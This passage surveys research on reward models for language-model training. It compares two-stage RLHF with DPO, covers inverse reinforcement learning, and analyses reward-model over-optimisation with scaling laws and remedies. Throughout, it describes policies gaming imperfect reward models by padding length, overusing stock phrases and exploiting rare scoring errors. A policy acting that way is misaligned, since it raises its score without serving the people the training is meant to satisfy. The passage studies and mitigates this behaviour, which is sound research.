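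Both results fit the prediction, but they have other possible explanations. A reward model cannot determine the wording of a reference summary it has never seen, so its ROUGE-L rankings may have been too inaccurate to help, whichever theory is correct. Two-word summaries leave little room for improvement, and 25 of them sampled at a temperature of 0.1 may include many duplicates. The two-word test is evidence against the idea that on-policy samples are enough on their own, since the policy also learned from its own samples in that test and barely improved.

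If the explanation is right, the advantage should also vanish with unlimited comparisons, because they would completely determine the best policy. But the gap is roughly constant across dataset sizes. Swamy and colleagues say that 93,000 comparisons are probably far too few to show this, which is reasonable but leaves the prediction untested.

Results on model size are mixed. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses pairwise comparisons as rewards for open-ended writing. The trained models' win rate against their starting models rose from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion, which would fit a generation–verification gap that widens with size. But in *Aletheia* (2026), a study of models trained to check code, the advantage of on-policy reinforcement learning over DPO fell from 23.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 6.7 at 14 billion. *Aletheia* compares training methods for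 a checker, so its result provides little evidence about how hard it is to write good prose.

### When direct training should win

A reward model can also lose important information. Shi and colleagues worked out how the better procedure depends on what each network can represent, assuming unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation.

| | Reward model can represent the true preferences | Reward model cannot |
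|---|---|---|
| **Policy network can represent the best policy** | Both reach the best policy | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy network cannot** | Two-stage training is at least as good | Either can win |

When neither network is adequate but both can represent the same scores, the procedures perform equally well, as in the equivalence theorem. The lower left case most closely matches Swamy and colleagues' explanation, because the scorer is adequate there but the policy is not.

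The experiments tested these cases with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on comparisons about safety, using an existing harmlessness scorer as the gold reward. Two-stage training did better than DPO when the policy learned from the gold reward with half of the policy's layers frozen. DPO did better when the reward model was instead weakened by training only its head and last layer, so a reward model does not help if it cannot learn what people prefer.

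With limited data, a reward model can have an advantage even when both networks are adequate. In a constructed task with two-token responses, where preferences depend on only k of the d features in the hidden representation, Shi and colleagues proved that the reward model's squared error falls roughly as k · log d / n with n comparisons, whereas DPO's falls only as d / n. The policy also has to learn the values q, which can involve all d features because they combine the preferences with the SFT network's tendencies. If d is 4,096 and k is 5% of that, k · log d is about 1,700, so the reward model would need fewer than half as many comparisons, leaving aside constants. Razin and colleagues, in their work on implicit reward models, point out that the result relies on an unusual form of reward model and an estimation method tailored to the task.

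All of this assumes a fixed set of comparisons. New judgements of the policy's latest responses add information, with or without a reward model. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified policy trained by DPO on fresh labels in each round. Each round brings the policy closer to the best one, so its next responses are more informative to compare. To reduce the error to ε, this method needs a number of comparisons proportional to log(1/ε). Any method limited to responses from the starting policy needs a number proportional to 1/ε² in the worst case. For ε = 0.1, these factors are 2.3 and 100.

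This gain depends on the new labels being accurate. In the summarisation experiment, the new labels came from a reward model trained on the old comparisons, so they could not supply this kind of information.

### Recognising a solution without being able to produce one

Razin and colleagues tested the related suggestion that implicit reward models rank responses less accurately than scalar-head models because implicit models have to learn to produce good responses as well as recognise them.

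An implicit score depends on how much a response's probability has changed. Suppose the correct answers to a question together have a probability of one in a billion, and training doubles the probability of each while very slightly lowering the probability of every incorrect answer. Correct answers now have positive scores and incorrect ones have negative scores, so the model ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one. It would still produce a correct answer only about twice in a billion attempts.

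Razin and colleagues proved more generally that every correct response can score at least δ above every incorrect one without the total probability of correct responses growing by more than a factor of e^(δ/β).

The researchers then trained both kinds of reward model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. Each prompt described a network that had at least one such cycle. The preferred response listed the points in an order that formed a cycle, and the rejected response listed them in an order that did not. Both reward models started from a Pythia model with one billion parameters. On new comparisons, the implicit reward model reached 99.3% accuracy and the scalar-head model 98.0%. When the researchers had the implicit model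 write its own answers, it produced no correct cycles, even for networks in its training data.

This refutes the claim that an implicit reward model must learn to generate good responses before it can recognise them. It also weakens part of the argument by Swamy and colleagues, who used the complexity of generation to explain why implicit models were less accurate on held-out summaries. Razin and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the implicit score's dependence on exact tokens.

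Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't establish whether a generation–verification gap explains why two-stage training produces better policies. If anything, it illustrates why direct training can disappoint, since a policy can fit its comparisons almost perfectly and still be unable to write a good response. A separate reward model might not have solved this, because reinforcement learning cannot reward a correct cycle that the policy never samples.

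### Rewards learned from demonstrations alone

Another way to separate the effect of the reward model from that of the comparisons is to learn a reward without comparisons. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by finding a score that ranks demonstrations above other behaviour. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey, gives the standard argument for preferring this to imitation. Early mistakes lead an imitator away from the demonstrations, so its total loss can grow with the square of the number of steps, but a learned reward can still guide a model in unfamiliar situations. Swamy and colleagues doubt that this argument applies to text, because a language model cannot go back and delete a mistake.

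They also proved that one simple version of the idea gives the same average update as SFT. In this version, training treats each demonstration as preferred to a response sampled from the policy, uses the policy's own log probabilities as the score, and replaces the log-sigmoid in the loss with a linear function. Lowering the probability of the policy's own samples has no effect on average, because the probabilities must add up to 1.

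A separate reward model can do better, but its training data must be chosen carefully. In *Inverse-RLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) used demonstrations written by GPT-4 to train much smaller models. A classifier trained to distinguish GPT-4's responses from a small model's can succeed by detecting phrases that GPT-4 uses often, which have little to do with quality. They therefore trained the reward model to distinguish the SFT network's responses from those of the same network before SFT. Both kinds of response come from nearly the same model, so training on the demonstrations should account for most of the difference.

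This reward model selected responses by best-of-n, and GPT-4 compared them with the SFT network's responses. On helpfulness prompts, the selected responses won 93% of the time and lost 3%. On harmlessness prompts, they won 68% and lost 18%. The results were close to those of a reward model trained on human comparisons, slightly worse for helpfulness and better for harmlessness. A reward model can therefore improve on supervised fine-tuning even when both learn from the same demonstrations.

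Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) later extended this to reinforcement learning in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*. They reduced each response to eight numbers, including its length, its topics and another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a simple classifier on these numbers to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's responses, and retrained it as the policy changed. The table shows win rates against the original three-billion-parameter chat model.

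| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| Learned reward, without SFT | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| SFT, then learned reward | 85.8% | 65.5% |

The reward did not come purely from demonstrations, since it also used ratings from another model. But using those ratings directly as the reward after SFT gave 73.8%, which is worse than SFT alone. The demonstrations must have helped by showing how much of each quality a good response has.

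*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses a language model as a critic. The critic compares an expert's answer with the policy's and picks the one it classifies as the expert's, and the policy earns a reward when the critic is wrong. On a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, this method beat the best alternative without an answer checker by 13.7% and nearly matched reinforcement learning with one. It also beat the alternatives on harder mathematics and on poetry.

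A learned reward does not always improve on SFT. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it beat SFT in seven of nine settings, and in some training runs the reward rose while accuracy did not. The reward may not need a separate network. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, SFT is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, with a reward for each token implicit in the trained network. Further training on that reward improved four models.

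Most of these methods cannot be expected to pass the demonstration ceiling by much. An ideal classifier, retrained as the policy changes, gives each response the score

r(x, y) = log[ d(y | x) / π(y | x) ]

where d is the demonstrators' probability of writing the response. Once the policy matches the demonstrators, this score is zero for every response and there is nothing left to improve. Cai and colleagues saw a version of this problem, as a critic judging single answers falls back on guessing when the policy's answers are as good as the expert's. The improvements over SFT are possible because SFT networks often fall short of their demonstrations.

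A reward model that stays fixed can push the policy further. If it is an ideal classifier of the kind that Sun and van der Schaar trained, its score is log(π_SFT / π₀), where π₀ is the network before SFT. Putting this into the reweighting formula gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_SFT(y | x) · [ π_SFT(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]^(1/β)

Training continues in the direction SFT had already moved the network. Suppose 70% of the demonstrations mention the poster's question, and SFT raised the network's rate from 20% to 60%. With β = 1, the new policy mentions it 90% of the time, more often than the demonstrators do. If mentioning the question makes summaries better, this can take the policy past the ceiling. If SFT had instead taught the network a stock phrase at the same rates, the policy would overuse the phrase to the same extent. The reward model would reward the phrase as much as the question, although a labeller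 comparing summaries with and without the phrase could tell whether it improves them.

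## How score and quality part as the policy moves away from the training data

A policy that overuses a stock phrase because the reward model scores it highly is a small case of over-optimisation. Training keeps raising the score, but past some point the responses stop improving or get worse. One cause is that the policy drifts during training and writes responses unlike those the reward model learned from, which makes the scores less reliable. The other is that selecting responses for their high scores favours those whose scores are too high, even if the reward model is right on average.

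### How selection favours errors

Suppose a score is a response's true quality plus a random error, and best-of-4 chooses among these summaries of the beach post (the numbers are invented).

| Summary | Quality | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | +0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.6 | +0.7 | 1.3 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.9 |

The errors average zero. Best-of-4 picks summary 3, which is better than the average summary, but its quality is less than half its score. It doesn't pick summary 2, the best of the four, because the error in that summary's score happens to be negative.

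Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case in which quality and error are independent and normally distributed. If both average zero, a response with score s has an expected quality of

s · Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

With equal variances, half of any high score is error. If both variances are 1, best-of-n gives these averages:

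| n | Score of the chosen response | Its quality | Quality with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

With this kind of noise, further selection makes the scores overestimate quality more and more, but it never lowers quality.

Quality can fall as n grows if very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose one response in a thousand, whatever its quality, has a feature that adds 10 to its score. At n = 16, such a response rarely turns up, and the average quality of the chosen response is 1.23. At n = 100, it is 1.61. At n = 1,000, it drops to about 0.97, because 63% of the time the sample contains at least one of these responses, and best-of-n almost always picks one of them.

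### How drift makes scores unreliable

Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example of drift. If longer answers are always better within the training data, the score may keep rising with length even after extra words stop improving the answer.

Unlimited comparisons of the same kind would not prevent this, as Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out. A network that cannot represent people's preferences exactly has to compromise, and training on the SFT network's responses finds the best compromise for those responses. Write θ_SFT for the resulting parameters, θ_π for the parameters that would work best on the current policy's responses, and L_π for the average loss on pairs of those responses. By definition,

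L_π(θ_SFT) ≥ L_π(θ_π)

The policy's responses normally have the same distribution as the reward model's training data only at the first step of reinforcement learning, when the policy is still the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. Ackermann and colleagues show what can happen after that in a two-dimensional task with a bumpy true reward and a reward network of only four hidden units. The network ranks points near the starting policy accurately. As the policy moves away, the network becomes less accurate, and the policy's true reward rises at first and then declines.

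Best-of-n sampling also moves responses away from the training data, even though it doesn't change the policy's parameters. The highest-scoring of 10,000 samples may be a response that the SFT model almost never writes, and the reward model's training data contains few responses like it.

### Measuring the gap with a gold reward

Finding the point at which quality starts to fall takes far more judgements than people can supply, so Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. Its score served as the gold reward. They used the model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model, using either best-of-n or PPO, and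 tracked the gold reward.

They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence from its starting point. For best-of-n the divergence follows directly from n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The gold reward rose and then fell. These curves fit the results well:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. A larger α means a steeper early rise, and a larger β means an earlier and sharper decline. Both have to be fitted for each reward model and each method. Gao and colleagues found the curves by trial and error, but they chose the best-of-n curve using only results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve cannot be right close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

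The team suggests that α reflects selection for noise, because this selection limits the gold reward from the start, and that β comes mostly from drift. This is plausible, but the example with the rare errors of 10 shows that noise alone can also cause a decline if the largest errors are big enough.

### Where the best-of-n curve peaks

The best-of-n curve is αd − βd², so its slope is α − 2βd. The slope is zero at

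d* = α / (2β), where the gain is R(d*) = α² / (4β)

At twice this distance, d = α/β, the gain is back to zero. Halving β doubles both the distance to the peak and the gain at the peak.

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25, values invented for illustration. The gain then peaks at 1 when d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4. Best-of-n sampling reaches that divergence when log n − (n − 1)/n = 4, which gives n ≈ 147.

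| n | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With 16 samples, the gain reaches 90% of its maximum. It would fall back to zero at about 24 million samples, because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1).

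### The effects of size and data

Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before the gold reward fell. With best-of-n sampling, α and β both changed smoothly with the number of parameters. With reinforcement learning, α stayed nearly constant and β shrank as the number of parameters grew.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes through a small dataset gave the same gold reward as one pass, but four times as many comparisons gave a much higher gold reward.

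A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller policy because its responses were better to begin with. But its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not exploit the reward model's errors any faster.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other. The KL penalty acted like early stopping, in that it kept the policy from moving too far but did not raise the gold reward at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this effect of the penalty may depend on their training settings.

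These curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can look different. Given 10 sampled answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a reward model with 12 million parameters chose "A sponge". From 100 samples it chose a sentence about a tornado, which had a much lower gold reward, and from 30,000 it chose a description of a pothole. The gold reward model also made a mistake, giving the pothole 0.55 and the sponge 0.48. The experiment compares a small reward model with a large one, so it doesn't measure where the large one differs from human judgment.

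### What later work confirmed and changed

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward. The curve Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning also fit these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse, so longer responses cannot be the only cause.

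Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The part that depends on K has a short proof. If the quality of responses is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a standard inequality limits the gain in quality to K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This limit is lowest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K), which explains why the gold reward rises at best with the square root of the KL divergence K. In the earlier example, σ is 1 and best-of-100 has a KL divergence of 3.6, so the limit is 2.69, and a perfect scorer reaches 2.51.

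The part that depends on M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and picking the best of those can gain only about σ√(2 log 2M). In this model, a comparison gives no information about responses outside the data, so the model leaves out how a judgement about one response carries over to others through the hidden representation. The only exception is one adjustable number that represents how much the data for different prompts overlap.

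The rule still described real reward models closely. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. Their formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The formula implies that the KL limit should rise with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and that adding data has steeply diminishing returns. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

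Generative reward models can also be over-optimised. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies with judges that compare two stories. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of human stories than judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched settings, the judges that answered immediately produced the policy with the higher peak.

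With four-billion-parameter judges and policies, the policy trained against the reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while the policy trained against the other judge peaked at 961. Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. A follow-up with a different gold judge was inconclusive. The result still adds to the evidence that accuracy on fixed comparisons poorly predicts how well a reward model holds up in training.

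### Evidence from current training practice

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* reported similar problems in December 2025. Reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, all built from one family of chat models, were each used to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The smallest and largest scored similarly on RewardBench, at 92.0% and 95.2%, but reinforcement learning went very differently with each. The policy trained with the smallest raised its score mainly by writing longer responses, while the one trained with the largest had much more stable response lengths and did best on a chat benchmark that corrects for style. The paper concludes that large reward models cope better with responses unlike their training data.

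Training also often became unstable or collapsed when prompts were unlike those in the reward model's comparisons. The developers therefore used only prompts from the comparisons, and removed those about mathematics and competitive programming because automatic checks are more reliable for those subjects. In an early run that kept the mathematics prompts, the policy's score on a mathematics competition fell by 2%.

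They also found two ways to keep training stable for longer with the seven-billion-parameter reward model. Originally, the best version of the policy before collapse came at step 350. Averaging the training loss over each response before averaging over responses moved this to step 550. Squeezing the scores into a range from −1 to 1, so that a few extreme scores could not dominate, moved it to step 950. This last change raised the chat benchmark score from 48.7 to 50.8 but lowered the style-corrected score from 46.6 to 45.8. The extra steps may have improved the responses' style more than their content.

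The 72-billion-parameter model needed none of these measures, not even a KL penalty. Its disadvantage is the compute needed to run a scorer several times the size of the policy. After this stage of training, the policies also scored 12 to 21 points lower on a test of following exact instructions, partly because the reward model rewarded qualities that conflicted with those instructions. NVIDIA corrected this with a later training stage that used automatic checks.

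### Collecting fresh comparisons

The most direct remedy for drift is to have people compare the current policy's responses and then retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gain is

k · (d/k) · [α − β log(d/k)] = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

The extra term is βd log k. Log k is 0.69 for two rounds, 1.10 for three and 1.39 for four, so each added round contributes less. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances from each round can be added together. It also implies that fresh comparisons don't reduce the part of the problem captured by α, which Gao and colleagues attribute to selection for noise.

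Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested iterated RLHF as a remedy with small models. The policy had 410 million parameters and most of the reward models had 70 million, while a seven-billion-parameter gold model labelled responses to 1,000 prompts in each of four rounds. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but the gains levelled off after about three, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but after four rounds it stayed positive past that point.

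Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones. Training then takes more compute with every round, and each round also requires new labels.

Restarting the policy from the SFT network each round was the safest choice. A policy that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once it had over-optimised, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. However, restarting discards what the policy has learned. It also breaks the assumption that distances add up across rounds, so the experiment does not directly test the formula of Gao and colleagues. The diminishing gains are still consistent with that formula.

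### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues tried to correct for drift without new labels. Some of the old comparisons involve responses that the current policy is still likely to write, and their method gives those comparisons more weight when retraining the reward model. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the weight is

w = [π(y_w | x) · π(y_l | x)] / [π_SFT(y_w | x) · π_SFT(y_l | x)]

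If the policy has become three times as likely to write the first response in a comparison and half as likely to write the second, the comparison gets a weight of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. With enough data, the weighted loss on old comparisons equals the ordinary loss on comparisons of the current policy's responses.

In practice, the weights vary enormously. If the policy is 10% more likely than the SFT network to write each token in a pair of 50-token summaries, that comparison's weight is about 14,000, and a few such comparisons would dominate training. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into about 1.01 and makes the correction very mild.

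The method still produced better policies. On the Reddit summaries, a one-billion-parameter policy trained with ordinary PPO beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, according to the gold reward model. With two retrained reward models, the figure rose to 73.6%. Gains on a chatbot task were only three or four points.

Much of the gain seems to come from another part of the method, a change to the KL penalty. After each retraining, the penalty measures distance from the latest policy instead of from the SFT network, so the policy can move further. In a separate set of runs, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, PPO with only this change won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference between the last two is uncertain.

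The method needs some extra training and the probability the SFT network assigns to each response in the comparisons. Developers who use public comparisons of other models' responses usually don't have those probabilities. Reweighting also can't supply judgements about kinds of responses that are absent from the old data.

### Letting the reward model see the policy's hidden states

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang and colleagues give the reward model the policy's hidden representations of a response. A small added module picks out the relevant information and combines it with the reward model's own representations before the scalar head computes the score. After each policy update, the method retrains the module and the head but not the reward model's backbone.

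The reward model provides the new training labels. For each prompt, the method labels the highest-scoring response as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. An extra term in the loss spreads the scores further apart.

Huang and colleagues tested this with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, was 28.4% with an ordinary reward model and 34.5% with the new method. Retraining only the scalar head, without the policy's hidden states, gave 31.0%. Adding the module without training it lowered the win rate to 24.4%, and feeding in random noise did about as badly. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to between 77% and 79%.

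This requires little additional computation, but training a reward model on labels from its own scores risks strengthening its existing biases. The results show no sign of this for length, since the new policies wrote slightly shorter responses than policies trained with the ordinary reward model did. However, the benchmark would not reveal a bias that its judge shares with the reward model.

### Ensembles and penalties for unfamiliar responses

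An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately, usually on the same comparisons. If their errors are independent, averaging the scores of four models cuts the variance of the error to a quarter. In the earlier example, this would raise the quality of the best of 16 responses from 1.25 to 1.58. Averaging does not remove errors that all the models share, and models with the same training data and starting network probably share many. Using the lowest score instead of the average is more cautious, because a response then needs a high score from every model to rank well.

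Coste and colleagues proposed ensembles against over-optimisation in 2023, but simple averaging gave only limited improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded the same year that ensembles reduce over-optimisation but don't eliminate it. Wolf and colleagues averaged the reward models from successive rounds and did no better than with the latest one alone, although ensembles helped more when the reward models were larger.

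Every member of an ensemble takes up memory and has to score every response. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, instead use a single network that represents its own uncertainty. It describes each response by a few active, non-negative factors and learns a probability distribution for each factor instead of a fixed value. They report less over-optimisation and better results on unfamiliar data. Keeping the output layer during reward training is another single-network remedy.

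A different approach lowers the scores of unfamiliar responses. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of a response, using ordinary responses from the policy. The predictions are good for familiar kinds of response and poor for unusual ones. The adjusted score is

r(x, y) − λ · ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

where T is the reward model's representation, P is the prediction and λ sets the size of the penalty. Computing the penalty costs about as much as computing the score.

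Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on school mathematics problems and used it for best-of-n sampling from a three-billion-parameter policy. Each cell below gives the highest accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512, in percent.

| Test | Score alone | Penalty alone | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 79.3 / 71.5 | 81.3 / 80.3 | 82.6 / 81.1 |
| Harder mathematics | 11.5 / 8.5 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 12.3 / 10.1 |
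| Varied difficult reasoning | 17.3 / 1.7 | 22.9 / 22.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

When responses were chosen by score alone, accuracy fell on all three tests as n grew, and on the reasoning test it fell nearly to zero. Adding the penalty prevented most of this loss. But the penalty alone did almost as well as the combination on school mathematics and better on the other two tests, so much of the improvement came from choosing typical responses and ignoring the reward model. In one example, a long, wrong solution ranked near the top of 1,000 responses by score and near the bottom after the penalty. It also lacked the final line required by the prompt, so its rank may have dropped because of the missing line and not the mistake.

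Choosing typical responses, like sampling at a low temperature, works when the policy's typical answer is right. But an excellent response can be as unusual as a bad one. If few of the policy's summaries mention that the weather is too poor for swimming, the penalty for unusual responses may lower the score of a summary that does.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, therefore adjust the amount of caution to how common extreme scores are. Plain best-of-n works better when extreme scores are rare, because it finds unusually good responses, while more caution is better when they are common, as in the example with errors of 10. Their method moves between the two and did better than fixed strategies on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. Knowing how common extreme scores are still does not show whether a particular response deserves its high score.

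## Telling the best responses from the merely good

A penalty for unfamiliar responses can stop a bad response from winning on a mistakenly high score, but it provides no way to tell which of two good responses is better. Telling them apart matters more as training goes on, because an improved policy writes mostly good responses.

In the earlier example, four answers of quality 1, 2, 3 and 4 have starting probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so their average quality is 2.0. The table gives the average quality after the same reweighting by e^(score/β), both when the scores are accurate and when the reward model swaps the scores of two neighbouring answers.

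| Scores | β = 2 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2.55 | 3.69 |
| Two worst answers swapped | 2.40 | 3.63 |
| Two best answers swapped | 2.50 | 3.03 |

With β = 0.5, swapping the two best answers does about ten times as much harm as swapping the two worst. After the two best are swapped, the policy gives the answer of quality 3 about 91% of the time and the best answer 6%. With β = 2, the stronger penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, where poor answers are still common, so swapping the two worst does more harm.

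### Why the highest scores dominate

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, prove a general version of this. They measure quality on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that the starting policy's responses are spread evenly along it, so a response of quality 0.9 is better than 90% of them. They also assume that a response's score depends only on its quality, that the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 as well, and that training finds the best policy for its KL penalty. If g(u) is the true quality of the responses that score u, the trained policy's average quality is

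∫₀¹ g(u) · e^(u/β) du / [β · (e^(1/β) − 1)]

The integral adds up the qualities g(u), each with the weight e^(u/β). With β = 0.1, responses with the top score get about 22,000 times the weight of those with the bottom score. The KL divergence depends only on β, because rearranging which responses get which scores doesn't change how the scores are distributed. The formula gives these averages for a policy that starts at 0.5:

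| Scores | β = 1 (KL 0.04) | β = 0.1 (KL 1.3) | β = 0.01 (KL 3.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Bottom half in reverse order | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Top half in reverse order | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Top tenth correct, the rest in reverse order | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.99 |

Reversing the order of the bottom half makes almost no difference. When the top half is reversed, the average peaks at about 0.63 and then falls back towards its starting value, much like the gold reward in the over-optimisation curves. The scorer in the last row ranks nine tenths of the responses in reverse order and makes the policy slightly worse at first, but the policy ends up almost as good as with accurate scores. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ranking the top tenth correctly is nearly enough at a moderate KL divergence, and that ranking the top 40% correctly brings the result close to the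 best possible.

The theorem assumes that equally good responses get equal scores, so the scorer can't have biases such as the one towards length. In the last row, the misranked responses also all score below the top tenth. If a bad response got a very high score, for example because of a rare scoring error, it would get the same enormous weight as an excellent one, so the scorer has to keep bad responses out of the top as well as rank the good ones.

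### What happens before training reaches the optimum

A real training run stops before it reaches the best policy, and some scoring errors matter less along the way. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse how probability moves during training. In the simplest case, where each response has its own adjustable number, training pushes that number up or down at a rate of

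π(y) · [r(y) − average score]

In the four-answer example, the answer of quality 3 starts with a push of 0.2 × (3 − 2) = 0.2, and the best answer starts with a push of 0.1 × (4 − 2) = 0.2. The merely good answer rises as fast as the best one because the policy samples it twice as often. If the reward model mistakenly gave the answer of quality 3 a score of 2, the average score would fall to 1.8. The best answer's push would then rise to 0.22, and no other answer's push would exceed 0.06.

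Shang and colleagues prove that a common, mediocre response can delay training for an arbitrarily long time, so scoring it too low can speed up improvement and scoring it too high can slow it down. They also show that wrong scores have little effect on training when the starting policy almost never writes the responses in question. But the probability below which this holds shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so it offers little protection in a long run.

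These results led to new accuracy measures that count harmful errors more heavily. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, the new measures usually predicted a trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was still sometimes weak.

### Comparisons between better responses

Few training comparisons are between two excellent responses. If both responses are sampled independently from the SFT network, one comparison in 100 is between two from its best tenth, and one in 10,000 is between two from its best hundredth. At those rates, the 93,000 comparisons in the Reddit summarisation experiments would include about 930 between responses in the best tenth, and only about nine between responses in the best hundredth. A stronger model writes excellent responses far more often, so one possible remedy is to train the reward model on that model's responses.

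Zhang and colleagues tried this with medical questions. For each of 5,000 prompts, they sampled two responses from Qwen3-8B-Base, the network the policy started from, and two from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. GPT-4.1 labelled every pair. They trained scalar-head reward models with the Bradley–Terry loss and used each one to train a policy. GPT-4.1 compared the policies' responses with those of Qwen3-8B, a chat model built on the same base. The policies were also tested on HealthBench, which grades medical answers against criteria written by physicians.

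| Comparisons used | Win rate against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting network's responses | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Gemini's responses | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.303 |

Gemini's responses were worse training data than the policy's own. Adding them to the policy's responses raised the win rate but not the HealthBench score. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned superficial features that a language-model judge favours. This is plausible because the judge also labelled the data.

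The experiment is too small to rule the remedy out. The combined dataset was twice as large as the others, and no run used an equally large set of 10,000 comparisons of the policy's own responses. The reward models trained for ten epochs instead of the usual one or two, so they may have memorised much of their data. They were also built on Llama while the policy was a Qwen model, and this kind of mismatch can do harm.

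### What a much larger dataset can do

*Skywork-Reward-V2*, which uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, is evidence that the approach can work with enough good data. Its 26 million comparisons come from public collections with more than 40 sources, so most of the responses are off-policy for any model trained with it.

The main difference is how carefully the data was labeled. In each of eight rounds, the developers found comparisons that their current reward model got wrong and had language models label similar comparisons from the unchecked data. In a second stage, reward models trained on the checked data filtered the remaining collections, and language models settled many cases where a reward model disagreed with the original label.

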